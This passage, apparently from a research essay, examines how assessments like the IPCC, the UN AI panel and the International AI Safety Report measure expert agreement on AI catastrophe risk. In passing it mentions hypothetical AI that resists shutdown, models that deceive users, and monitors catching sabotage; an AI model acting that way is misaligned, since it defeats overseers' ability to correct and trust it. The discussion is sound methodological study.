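Authors may reasonably keep quiet about a finding because it lies outside their specialty, or because the deadline is close and the point is small. A no-objection procedure has only two outcomes, so it can't supply a three-level rating. It also hides some disputes, because a team that can't agree on a sentence may drop it or make it vaguer. The remaining findings will then suggest more agreement on the subject than there is.

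The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation for a group of scientists who help enforce the EU's AI Act, requires the group to adopt voting rules that include a "silence procedure". Under this procedure, a text normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

It is unclear whether an IPCC consensus covers everything experts believe or only what they can all accept. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, find both readings among people who have observed or taken part in the process. Guidance for the sixth report asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" without explaining what that meant. De Pryck and Hulme also describe a dispute over sea-level rise in the fourth report, in which the climate scientist James Hansen argued that the need for consensus had led authors to discount new and still uncertain research on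 ice sheets, making the projections much too cautious. A team writing about AI catastrophe would face the same temptation to discount high estimates, which are both the most contested and the most important to a government deciding how to prepare.

In a separate step, the IPCC's 195 member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but their unanimous approval reveals very little about how many of the authors agreed. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this step with securing political support, but notes that it brings negotiation into a scientific summary and may affect what gets emphasized or softened. A delegate can accept a sentence because it doesn't harm her country's interests, whatever she thinks of the evidence. The IPCC's rules allow formal minority reports on these summaries,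 but De Pryck and Hulme report that they are rarely used.

### The United Nations panel

The closest counterpart to the IPCC for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established in 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members in February 2026 and the General Assembly then appointed them for three years, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

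The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, about three months after it first met, whereas IPCC reports take years. The members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They state that they had full discretion over the content. Their mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement.

The panel's members describe their own agreement in one short passage, which affirms "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous") and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. "Broad" might mean 38 of the 40 members or only 25. A larger problem is that the passage covers the whole report, whereas an agreement rating applies to a particular sentence. The passage would still be true if all 40 members accepted what the panel writes about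 translation errors in African languages but half had doubts about what it writes on catastrophe.

The panel doesn't rate agreement or confidence for any of its findings. It writes that the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. It doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

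The panel does report disagreement on other subjects. The economic forecasts it presents range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises about tenfold. It also lists topics on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, though the listed topics are only examples, so the omission may mean little. But a reader could easily conclude that experts agree more about losing control of AI than about its effect on employment. The AI Impacts survey doesn't support that conclusion, since answers to its question about losing control were just as scattered as answers to its other questions.

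In the panel's defence, its 40 members may well agree on the sentence they chose. They claim only that the risk grows, and someone who thinks it has grown from 0.01% to 0.1% can accept that as easily as someone who thinks it has grown from 10% to 25%. If so, agreement on the sentence is high, but the sentence leaves out the most important dispute, which is about how large the risk is.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the panel of presenting a smoothed consensus. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and adopt calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty. They slightly misquote the panel as saying that no member endorses every point. The panel wrote only that no member is *expected* to, which leaves readers knowing even less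 about how far the members agree. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other main assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England. Its second edition came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026). More than 30 people wrote it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as Chair. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations commented on the draft, as did a group of senior advisers.

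The disclaimer in this edition goes further than the UN panel's. It states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government. If the disclaimer is taken literally, Bengio and colleagues claim no author agreement at all. That is reasonable for people summarizing other people's research, but it means nobody could work out an author-agreement rating from the published text.

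A text could end up with this status under the founding rules. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedures for the first report, let the Chair appoint the writers and make the final decision on content, including its wording. The countries' nominees had an advisory role. If they couldn't reach consensus, the Chair decided, and nominees who still disagreed could have their views recorded in footnotes or an appendix. The rules did not mention this right for the writers. They also required the report to state where experts agreed and to explain where and why "the wider expert community" did not, so they dealt with disagreement in the field more than disagreement among the writers.

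Successive versions have described the disagreements about loss of control differently. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorted experts into three groups: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Bengio and colleagues (2026) described two groups, experts who find such scenarios implausible and experts who find them likely enough to merit attention given their severity.

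The people who think loss of control is likely no longer have their own group. An expert who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 90% could both belong to the second group, although the first is much closer in percentage points to a sceptic at 0.1%. Readers can't tell whether opinion changed between the two editions or the writers merged two categories. Neither edition's summary of expert opinion on loss of control gives the size of any group, and the 2026 section on the subject has no agreement or confidence ratings.

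Bengio and colleagues explain that the experts disagree about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. This explanation is much more useful than the words "low agreement" would have been, and more than the UN panel offers on the subject.

The two assessments overlap too much to serve as independent checks on each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly.

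### What the choice of authors does to the rating

Suppose a team of ten authors rates agreement as high whenever at least eight of them take the same side on a statement. If the field is evenly split and the team is chosen at random, each author's view is like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 56 have at least eight heads and another 56 have at least eight tails. About 11% of such teams (112 in 1,024) would therefore report high agreement on a question that divides the field in half.

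Suppose the field is still evenly split but the pool of candidates isn't. Nominators may know more researchers on one side, so that 70% of their nominees lean that way. The chance that at least eight members of a team of ten lean that way is then about 38%. Luck matters less in larger teams, as the same calculation for a team of 40 shows.

| Size of team | Even pool: at least 80% on one side | Pool with 70% on one side: at least 80% on that side |
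|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 38% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 11% |

A team of 40 drawn from an even pool will almost never look united by chance. But a larger team also reproduces the pool's bias more faithfully. On average, 28 of 40 authors drawn from the tilted pool will be on the favoured side, and that side will hold a majority about 99% of the time. An author-agreement rating therefore partly measures how the authors were chosen.

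Real selectors don't draw names at random, and for AI catastrophe the possible pools differ by far more than 70 to 30. A team recruited from the AI Impacts respondents would probably split over the sentence "the chance is below 5%", while a team recruited from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security would reject it unanimously, though the questions in the two surveys differed somewhat.

Tucker and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the UN panel's choice of topics. They find it unclear why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much space compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but argue that without a published method for ranking topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or who was on the panel. Readers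 likewise can't tell which of these a high agreement rating reflects.

### Why ask the authors at all?

Authors know the material better than almost anyone a survey could reach. They have spent months studying the evidence, reading reviewers' objections and arguing with colleagues who disagree, whereas a survey respondent may spend a few minutes on the question. Discussion can also expose misunderstandings that a questionnaire would record as differences of opinion. An assessment can also involve people whom surveys miss, such as Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey but is a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report.

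De Pryck and Hulme reject the common view that trained people who reason properly from the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. On that view, a team that fails to agree either hasn't tried hard enough or has let personal values intrude. They cite an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which similarly qualified groups drew quite different conclusions from identical data. If that can happen with existing data, it's hard to see why we should expect authors to agree about an event that has never occurred.

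Authors are less accountable than their names on the cover suggest, because under the disclaimers in both AI assessments, no author has to stand behind any particular sentence. If a journalist asked a member of the UN panel to defend its passage on loss of control, the member could accurately reply that members need not endorse every point. Accountability can make author agreement valuable only if readers know who agreed to what.

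Author agreement is useful for showing whether the people who studied the evidence most closely support their own headline finding. If ten authors are split five to five over a finding they publish jointly, readers would want to know. But author agreement is a poor measure of how divided the field is, because whoever selects the authors can change the result by choosing different people, even if no expert changes their mind.

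### Remedies

*Balanced appointment* directly corrects for a pool that leans to one side. If the selectors appoint five authors from each side, neither luck nor a skewed list of nominations can produce a false consensus. However, the initial split is then no evidence of opinion in the field, because the selectors chose it. Only later changes of mind are informative. If the team ends at eight to two, three people have changed sides after hearing the other case, which is worth reporting. Balance also requires selectors to know where candidates stand before appointing them, and an author chosen to represent a side may feel obliged to stay on it. The UN panel is balanced by gender and draws members from every region and many disciplines, none of which guarantees a balance of views on catastrophe.

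The easiest improvement is probably to collect initial ratings in secret. Mastrandrea and colleagues already recommend that authors write down their judgements before discussing them, so a team would only need to publish the anonymous estimates from before and after the discussion. Readers could then see whether a group agreed from the start or converged later, but not whether pressure or persuasion caused the convergence. Authors who know that their estimates will be published might adjust them a little, and in a team of ten, colleagues may guess who wrote what.

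*Published votes* would record how many authors disagree instead of leaving dissent unstated. De Pryck and Hulme discuss a proposal by the political scientist David Guston for voting in scientific assessments, and note that courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimity. A vote of eight to two on "the chance is below 5%" is clearer than "broad agreement", but it doesn't show whether the two dissenters put the chance at 6% or 60%, so a team would do well to publish each author's estimate too.

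Who votes also matters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts draft the UN panel's annual report and that an Advisory Council approve it, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, with notes of dissenting opinions. The council could also amend the report by the same majority, to encourage political support. The council's votes would therefore resemble the IPCC's approval by governments more than agreement among authors.

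Some scientists will worry that opponents will use published votes to discredit an assessment. This worry has some basis, since De Pryck and Hulme describe critics of the IPCC who treat any dissenting minority as enough to discredit a consensus. But the tactic works because the IPCC's authority appears to rest on unanimity. An assessment of AI catastrophe would not give that impression, because people who follow the news already know that prominent experts disagree.

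*Signed dissents* give readers the reasons behind a minority view, which votes and estimates cannot do. They also restore some accountability for the people who sign. But writing one takes time and may annoy colleagues, so few people do it, and a lack of dissents is no better evidence of agreement than silence in a meeting. A team could make dissent easier by asking every author to mark each headline finding as "agree", "disagree" or "outside my expertise", and inviting those who disagree to add a paragraph. If only two of ten authors understand the experiments behind a finding, the third option keeps the other eight from being counted as agreeing when they are only trusting their colleagues.

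This would let readers see what a team thinks, though it would not make the team representative of its field. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and collecting private estimates from its 40 members on a dozen headline findings would probably take less time than one of its online meetings.

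## Agreement in the published literature

Instead of relying on a report's authors, an assessor can measure agreement in the papers they reviewed. She can search a database, sort the papers by conclusion and report the percentage that support a claim, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work. Literature agreement is harder to rig than author agreement, because someone has to appoint the authors. But the percentage depends on several choices that readers rarely notice. For example, including papers that take no position in the total can turn an overwhelming majority into a tiny minority.

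### How to count papers

Climate researchers have counted several times how many papers accept that humans are causing global warming. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known count. An assessor of AI catastrophe would have to follow much the same steps.

Measuring agreement in the literature starts with defining the claim. Cook and colleagues wanted to know how many papers accept that human activity is very likely causing most of the current warming. They counted an abstract as an endorsement if it attributed more than half of the warming to humans, but also if it only stated or implied that humans contribute. A similar scheme for AI would put "AI could cause a catastrophe" in the same category as "AI will probably cause a catastrophe", although an expert who puts the probability at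 0.1% can accept the first statement.

Cook and colleagues searched the Web of Science, an index of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". They found 12,465 and dropped 521 that lacked an abstract, lacked peer review or had nothing to do with climate, which left 11,944. Searching for "climate change" would have produced 43,548 papers, and "climate" 128,440. None of these sets is the definitive climate literature, so an assessor has to defend her search terms as well as her result.

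Someone then has to read and classify the abstracts. Cook and colleagues used 24 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, and 12 of them did 97% of the work. Two volunteers, who saw only the title and abstract, independently rated each abstract on a seven-level scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection, with "no position" in the middle. They initially disagreed on 33% of the ratings. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person settled those.

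The raters accepted that humans cause global warming, which Cook and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced their ratings. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), a critique in the same journal, adds that the team did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. An assessor of AI risk could partly address these problems by pairing a rater who is worried about catastrophe with one who isn't. If these mixed pairs disagreed much more often than pairs from the same side, she would know that the ratings partly reflected the raters' own views.

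### Papers that take no position

Of the abstracts, 66.4% took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. Among those that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. This is the study's famous figure, but people who repeat it often leave out that it excludes abstracts with no position.

The choice of denominator matters even more when a literature is less one-sided. Suppose a search on some claim about AI finds 1,000 papers, of which 40 support the claim, 10 reject it and 950 take no position. Support is 80% if the assessor leaves out the papers that take no position (40 of 50), 4% if she keeps them in the total (40 of 1,000), and 99% if she counts them as accepting the claim (990 of 1,000).

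| Treatment of silent papers | Invented AI literature | Cook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 97.1% |
| Keep them in the total | 4% | 32.6% |
| Count them as support | 99% | 99% |

The bottom row is the least useful because it counts papers that take no position as support, which makes the two literatures look identical. Among papers that do take a position, one in five rejects the AI claim, compared with about one in fifty for the climate claim.

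*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) sampled 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. A separate search using keywords typical of sceptics found 28. The paper concluded that the consensus exceeds 99% "as a proportion of the total publications". These counts show that published rejection is extremely rare, but whether they also show agreement depends on what the researchers who wrote the other papers think.

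Climate researchers argue plausibly that scientists whose abstracts take no position on human-caused warming mostly accept it. Scientists write about open questions and seldom restate settled ones, just as few biologists announce that they accept evolution. Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text, and 1,200 replied. Among papers whose abstracts had taken no position, the authors rated 53.8% as endorsing human causation. Among papers with a position, the share endorsing it was 97.1% when rated by abstract and 97.2% when rated by the authors. Only 14% of the authors responded, but there is no sign that many papers with neutral abstracts rejected human causation.

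The same check could greatly lower the support figure for the invented AI literature, because the original 80% came from only 50 papers. If 480 of the 950 silent papers took a position in the full text, and these split evenly, support among papers with a position would fall from 80% to 53%.

Raters can also disagree about what counts as silence. In 2004, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes put endorsement at 75% across 928 abstracts, assuming that papers about the effects of warming or about cutting emissions implicitly accept its cause. Cook and colleagues applied stricter rules to almost the same set of papers and got 28%. Neither found any rejections. These two careful readings differed by 47 percentage points, but both would give 100% if silent papers were excluded. An assessor can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the raw numbers (for example, 40 for, 10 against, 950 silent).

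### Deriving the rating from systematic reviews

A consensus count gives a careless paper as much weight as an excellent one. Systematic reviews are meant to correct this, and Miersch and colleagues propose basing IPCC confidence statements on them. A systematic review starts much like a consensus count, with a precise question, a documented search and explicit rules for including studies. The reviewers then extract each study's results, judge its quality and assess the whole body of evidence by a stated method.

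In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx recommended borrowing from GRADE, a system that health researchers use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. The IPCC workshop paper of February 2026 lists five things that GRADE assessments typically consider: bias within studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and unpublished studies. Inconsistency lowers a GRADE score, so authors who added a separate agreement rating would have to avoid counting it twice.

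Miersch and colleagues ask authors to record how the evidence led to the confidence level and suggest intermediate steps where no systematic review exists. Their framework covers only policies that have already run, and in practice it requires a good number of studies that measured comparable outcomes.

Agreement about carbon pricing can be reported as a count. In a thesis on climate policy, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt combined studies of 21 pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced greenhouse gas emissions, by between 5% and 21%. The denominator is clear because every scheme in the review has a measured result. "At least 17 of 21" is a more informative agreement rating than "high".

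Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues, in *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments*, write that a quantitative review needs a comprehensive body of relevant evidence, and that its question should specify a population, the scenarios to compare and a measurable outcome. One of their examples asks at what level of sea-level rise the coastal megacities of southeast Asia reach the limits of adaptation. Nobody has observed that level yet, but researchers can combine sea-level projections with records of past floods. "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" has a clear enough outcome and population, but researchers have no past cases and no agreed model to project from.

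Ford and colleagues also warn reviewers to check whether the results reported in a literature rest on empirical data. They cite a review of investment in water-related ecological infrastructure, in which most of the reported results were proposals without such data. Reviewers of the literature on AI catastrophe should expect a similar problem.

(Ford and colleagues describe the IPCC's rating as agreement "among experts", although two of them sat on the committee behind the workshop paper, which puts it in the literature.)

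### When agreement is not support

Even if the assessor solves the denominator problem and finds that every relevant study agrees with a claim, she may have learned little about whether it's true. Philosophers of science have debated this mainly for climate models, which often share code and simplifying assumptions. Most of these philosophers think agreement between such models adds little support for a prediction, because the models are not independent enough.

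In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier uses the philosopher Wendy Parker's definition of agreement, on which models agree on a hypothesis if each model's output implies that it is true. He argues that such agreement is reliable evidence when the hypotheses being compared are mutually exclusive, but unreliable when they overlap.

Dethier's example with exclusive hypotheses uses ten fairly poor models, each only 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis that is true as one that is false. If the models were independent, their joint support would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. He then assumes that the models have so much in common that a false hypothesis would explain their clustering five times as well as a true one. Dividing 58 by five leaves about 12, so someone who began at 50% should now be more than 90% confident, despite the models'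 weakness and shared flaws.

When hypotheses overlap, models can agree unanimously on more than one of them. Suppose every model's estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Every estimate is then also between 1°C and 5°C, so the models' agreement can't be a reason to prefer either range. A verdict of "all agree" also omits the useful information, which is where the estimates fall within the range.

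Agreement can pick out a single range if researchers know how far off each measurement is likely to be. Dethier mentions the physicist Jean Perrin, who compared several estimates of Avogadro's number (which relates the mass of a substance to the number of its molecules). Perrin knew the approximate error of each method, so he could look for the one set of values that fitted them all. Climate modellers usually don't know their models' errors that well, and people who write about AI catastrophe certainly don't know how far off their arguments are likely to be.

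The panel of twenty has this problem. "The chance of AI catastrophe is below 25%" and "the chance is below 5%" overlap, so every study that supports 1% agrees with both. An assessor who wants agreement to count as support should compare statements that exclude each other, such as "below 5%" and "5% or more."

Ford and colleagues describe a similar problem in the reporting of sea levels. The IPCC gave likely ranges for the rise by 2100 that reached about one metre under high emissions, counting only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. On the same evidence, it could have stated with high confidence that the rise will stay below 2.5 metres. The published ranges might lead readers to wrongly rule out anything above a metre, while the 2.5-metre statement might lead them to think two metres is as likely as one.

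### When the IPCC declined to give a number

The IPCC has openly reported a case where the literature agreed on a range but not on a value within it. Its fourth report, in 2007, gave a best estimate for climate sensitivity of about 3°C. The fifth, in 2013, gave a "likely" range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C but no best estimate, and a footnote explained that lines of evidence and studies did not agree on a value. Estimates based on the warming observed so far tended to be lower than estimates from climate models.

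The IPCC's fifth report kept the likely range for climate sensitivity, which the evidence supported, and explained why it gave no best estimate. Averaging the studies would have hidden the reason for the disagreement, and attaching "low agreement" to 3°C would have left readers to guess what the disagreement was about. The sixth report, in 2021, restored the best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, after researchers had done more work to reconcile the lines of evidence.

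An AI assessment could follow this precedent by declining to give a best estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Every line of evidence on climate sensitivity produced a figure in degrees, so the IPCC authors could find a range that covered most of the figures, and later measurements could bring them closer together. This would be harder to do for AI catastrophe, because most papers on it give no comparable figures.

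### What happens with AI catastrophe

Few papers on the subject state a probability, so a coder would often have to guess one. A paper might argue, for example, that an AI with badly chosen goals would resist being switched off. Its author might put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, or at 0.1% because she doubts that anyone will build such a system. To avoid guessing, the coder could record that the paper gives no probability, but doing this consistently would exclude most of the sample. The coder could instead use the weaker claim that "AI could cause a catastrophe", but nearly everyone agrees with that, including the sceptic at 0.1%.

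Much of this literature also consists of conceptual argument, which weakens the case for treating agreement as support. Dethier presumes that climate models do better than chance because researchers have tested them extensively against observations. Nobody can test an argument about human extinction that way. Shared premises weaken the case further. If ten papers all rely on the same assumption about how advanced AI will behave, and the last nine would have reached the same conclusion whether or not it was true, the ten together provide only as much evidence as one. With Dethier's likelihood ratio of 1.5 per source, someone who began at 50% should then move to 60%, compared with more than 90% in his own example.

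Shared authorship can similarly distort the count. In the invented literature, suppose that one research group wrote 31 of the 40 supporting papers, nine other groups wrote one each, and ten more groups wrote one rejection each. Support is 80% by paper (40 of 50) and 50% by group (10 of 20). Neither unit is obviously right, because a productive group may have more to say, but an assessor should report both if they differ this much.

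The largest distortion probably comes from sceptics who don't write about the subject. A climate scientist who accepts human causation will go on publishing about climate, so her papers are counted even if they take no position on the cause. A computer scientist who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd will most likely publish about something else, so her view won't appear in a search for papers on catastrophe. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of them worried and half sceptical. Each worried researcher writes two papers about the risk, and one in ten sceptics writes a single paper dismissing it. The literature would then show about 95% agreement (100 papers to five), although the researchers are evenly split.

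There is some evidence of this pattern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that media and opinion pieces sometimes cover criticism of the idea of AI existential risk extensively, while academics have paid this criticism much less attention. The reference list of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes articles from The Telegraph and The Hill and a Medium post. Field's survey also suggests this pattern, since it found a link between low concern and unfamiliarity with the safety literature, and people who haven't read a literature rarely contribute to it. In that survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

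The reviewer could add newspaper essays and blog posts. According to the IPCC workshop paper, systematic methods can accommodate material from outside journals. But she would then have to decide how many opinion pieces count as much as one paper. She would also have to include the many essays that worried researchers post online, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

Search terms can also bias the sample. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a systematic review of large-scale harms from AI, used terms such as "existential risk", "extinction risk" and "catastrophic harm". These terms suit a catalogue of risks, but in a count of opinions they would favour papers by people who find them useful, along with a few by critics who attack them, and would miss a paper arguing that progress in AI will soon level off.

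Existing reviews mostly record which risks a paper discusses, and don't report the share of papers for and against a claim. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts documents by which of 24 kinds of AI risk they cover. The median document covers eight, and none covers all 24. This classification doesn't show how likely a document's authors think each risk is.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) prompts a language model to code how research papers frame the risks of AI and what positions they take, including positions that a paper argues against. However, the prompts call for a single code to cover opposing positions on the same risk. A tally of codes would therefore show how many papers engage with a risk such as loss of control, without separating believers from sceptics. Coding the two sides separately would be a fairly small change, and language models have made this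 cheap to do for thousands of papers, but it would still miss sceptics who don't publish.

### Claims that the literature can rate

Literature agreement works best for claims that several independent groups have tested, where each study could have come out either way and researchers would have published either result. Many claims about current AI systems could meet these conditions. One example is "safety training of a given kind makes models deceive their users less often in tests". This claim and its rival, that the training makes no difference or increases deception, can't both be true, and each experiment produces a rate that reviewers can compare. If 14 of 18 experiments found a reduction, an assessor could report that in the same form as the result on carbon pricing. She could also use this form for the claim that "monitors that read a model's written reasoning catch more sabotage than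 monitors that see only its actions".

The larger argument about AI catastrophe depends on some of these claims. Someone who expects AI companies to keep control of their systems is presumably assuming that safety training works or that monitors will notice when it fails. But a high rating applies only to the claim the experiments tested. In GRADE's terms, an experiment on a 2026 model is indirect evidence about a far more capable successor, and agreement among 18 such experiments doesn't make the evidence more direct.

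An assessment should currently state that the literature supports no agreement rating for the probability of catastrophe and explain why, as the IPCC did in its footnote on climate sensitivity. A rating of "low agreement" would wrongly imply that researchers have estimated the probability in many studies and obtained conflicting results. Most of the conflicting estimates come from surveys and interviews, where people give a number without having to publish an argument for it.

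## Agreement between rival research communities

Survey respondents can also report what they studied, which methods they use and whom they work with. An assessor can then group their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe by research community and see whether communities with different backgrounds give similar answers. If forty machine-learning researchers who trained in the same few laboratories all put the chance below 5%, they may just be repeating what they learned there. Shared training can't explain why the two groups agree if twenty of those researchers and twenty professional forecasters separately arrive at estimates below 5%.

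### Why a rival's agreement is worth more

Suppose a study claims that a certain kind of safety training fails to stop models from deceiving their users. Worried researchers would accept this claim 95% of the time if it were true, but also 50% of the time if it were false, because it fits what they already expect. Their acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 95/50, or 1.9. Sceptical researchers are harder to convince and would accept it 40% of the time if it were true and 4% if it were false, so their acceptance multiplies the odds by 10. Someone who began at 50% should move to about 66% if the worried group accepts the claim, and to about 91% if the sceptics do. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning explains why people take notice when a critic concedes a point.

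Independence matters even when nobody leans either way. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error has a variance (its average squared size) of v. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is v/n, so a large panel is much more accurate than one person. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is larger, at (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). A panel of m fully independent people would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

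m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Fifty people whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent opinions, and adding more people with the same correlation can't raise the total above two. A single outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add one more, provided the assessor gives her more weight than each of the fifty. Splitting the fifty places between two communities with unrelated errors would raise the total to about 3.8.

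r describes people's errors, and nobody can measure the errors in estimates of AI catastrophe without knowing the right answer. Close agreement within a group doesn't reveal these errors, because a group that shares one mistake looks the same as a group that is right. An assessor has to guess r from what she can observe, such as shared teachers, data and methods, or people's errors on other questions since settled.

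### When consensus is a sign of knowledge

The philosophical version of this problem is about why people agree. Their consensus is good evidence for a claim if the claim's truth best explains it, but poor evidence if they would probably have agreed even if the claim were false.

Experts might agree because they copied one another, so the members of a consensus need some *independence*. They also need *diversity*, because people who never talk can still share a method and its blind spots. For example, everyone who estimates risk from the history of earlier technologies could miss an unprecedented danger, and those who reason from theories about goal-seeking machines could all be wrong if real systems don't fit the theories.

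Even independent and diverse groups can have a *shared bias*. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to play down the risk of catastrophe, and safety researchers have a professional reason to take it seriously. If these two groups agreed on the size of the risk, their biases could hardly explain the agreement. But both gain if people believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, so their agreement on that claim is weaker evidence. Whether two communities are rivals therefore depends partly on the claim being rated.

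Reading experts' reasons may not show whether their judgements are independent. In *Expert judgment in climate science*, Majszak and Jebeile (2023) note that philosophers usually tell outsiders to judge experts by criteria such as the soundness of their arguments, their track record, their lack of bias and how far they agree with each other. They argue that these criteria leave out much of what makes an expert's judgement useful in climate science, including intuition, values and "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people pick up through long immersion in a research community. Much of this process is opaque, so two experts may not be able to explain fully why they agree. But if tacit knowledge comes from immersion in a community, people who trained together probably share some errors as well as skills, which makes training a reasonable, if crude, guide to r.

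### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to bring two communities to agreement on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, whose track records came from questions on things like elections and gold prices. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general.

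Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in a 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and participants could revise once more. Most spent dozens of hours on this, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023).

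The organizers set aside prize money for accurate short-range forecasts, to be paid in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for forecasts about 2100, so they also used a method they call reciprocal scoring, which asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would answer and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave cash prizes to the people whose explanations their teammates voted most useful. The published results for long-range risks mostly use people's own estimates, which carried no direct reward.

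Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the final medians. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. It also asked about an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
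| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| More than 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| More than 10% of people die | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

Both medians support the sentence "the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is below 5%". They fall on opposite sides of "below 1%".

Months of argument did little to close the gap. In the private first round, the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI specialists. By the end, they were 0.38% and 3%. The difference shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the specialists lowered their forecasts, since the superforecasters lowered theirs too and so moved further from the specialists. The ratio between the medians fell from 12 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez that the change is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts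 as independent, but that he wouldn't put much weight on it. He added that the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to their teammates.

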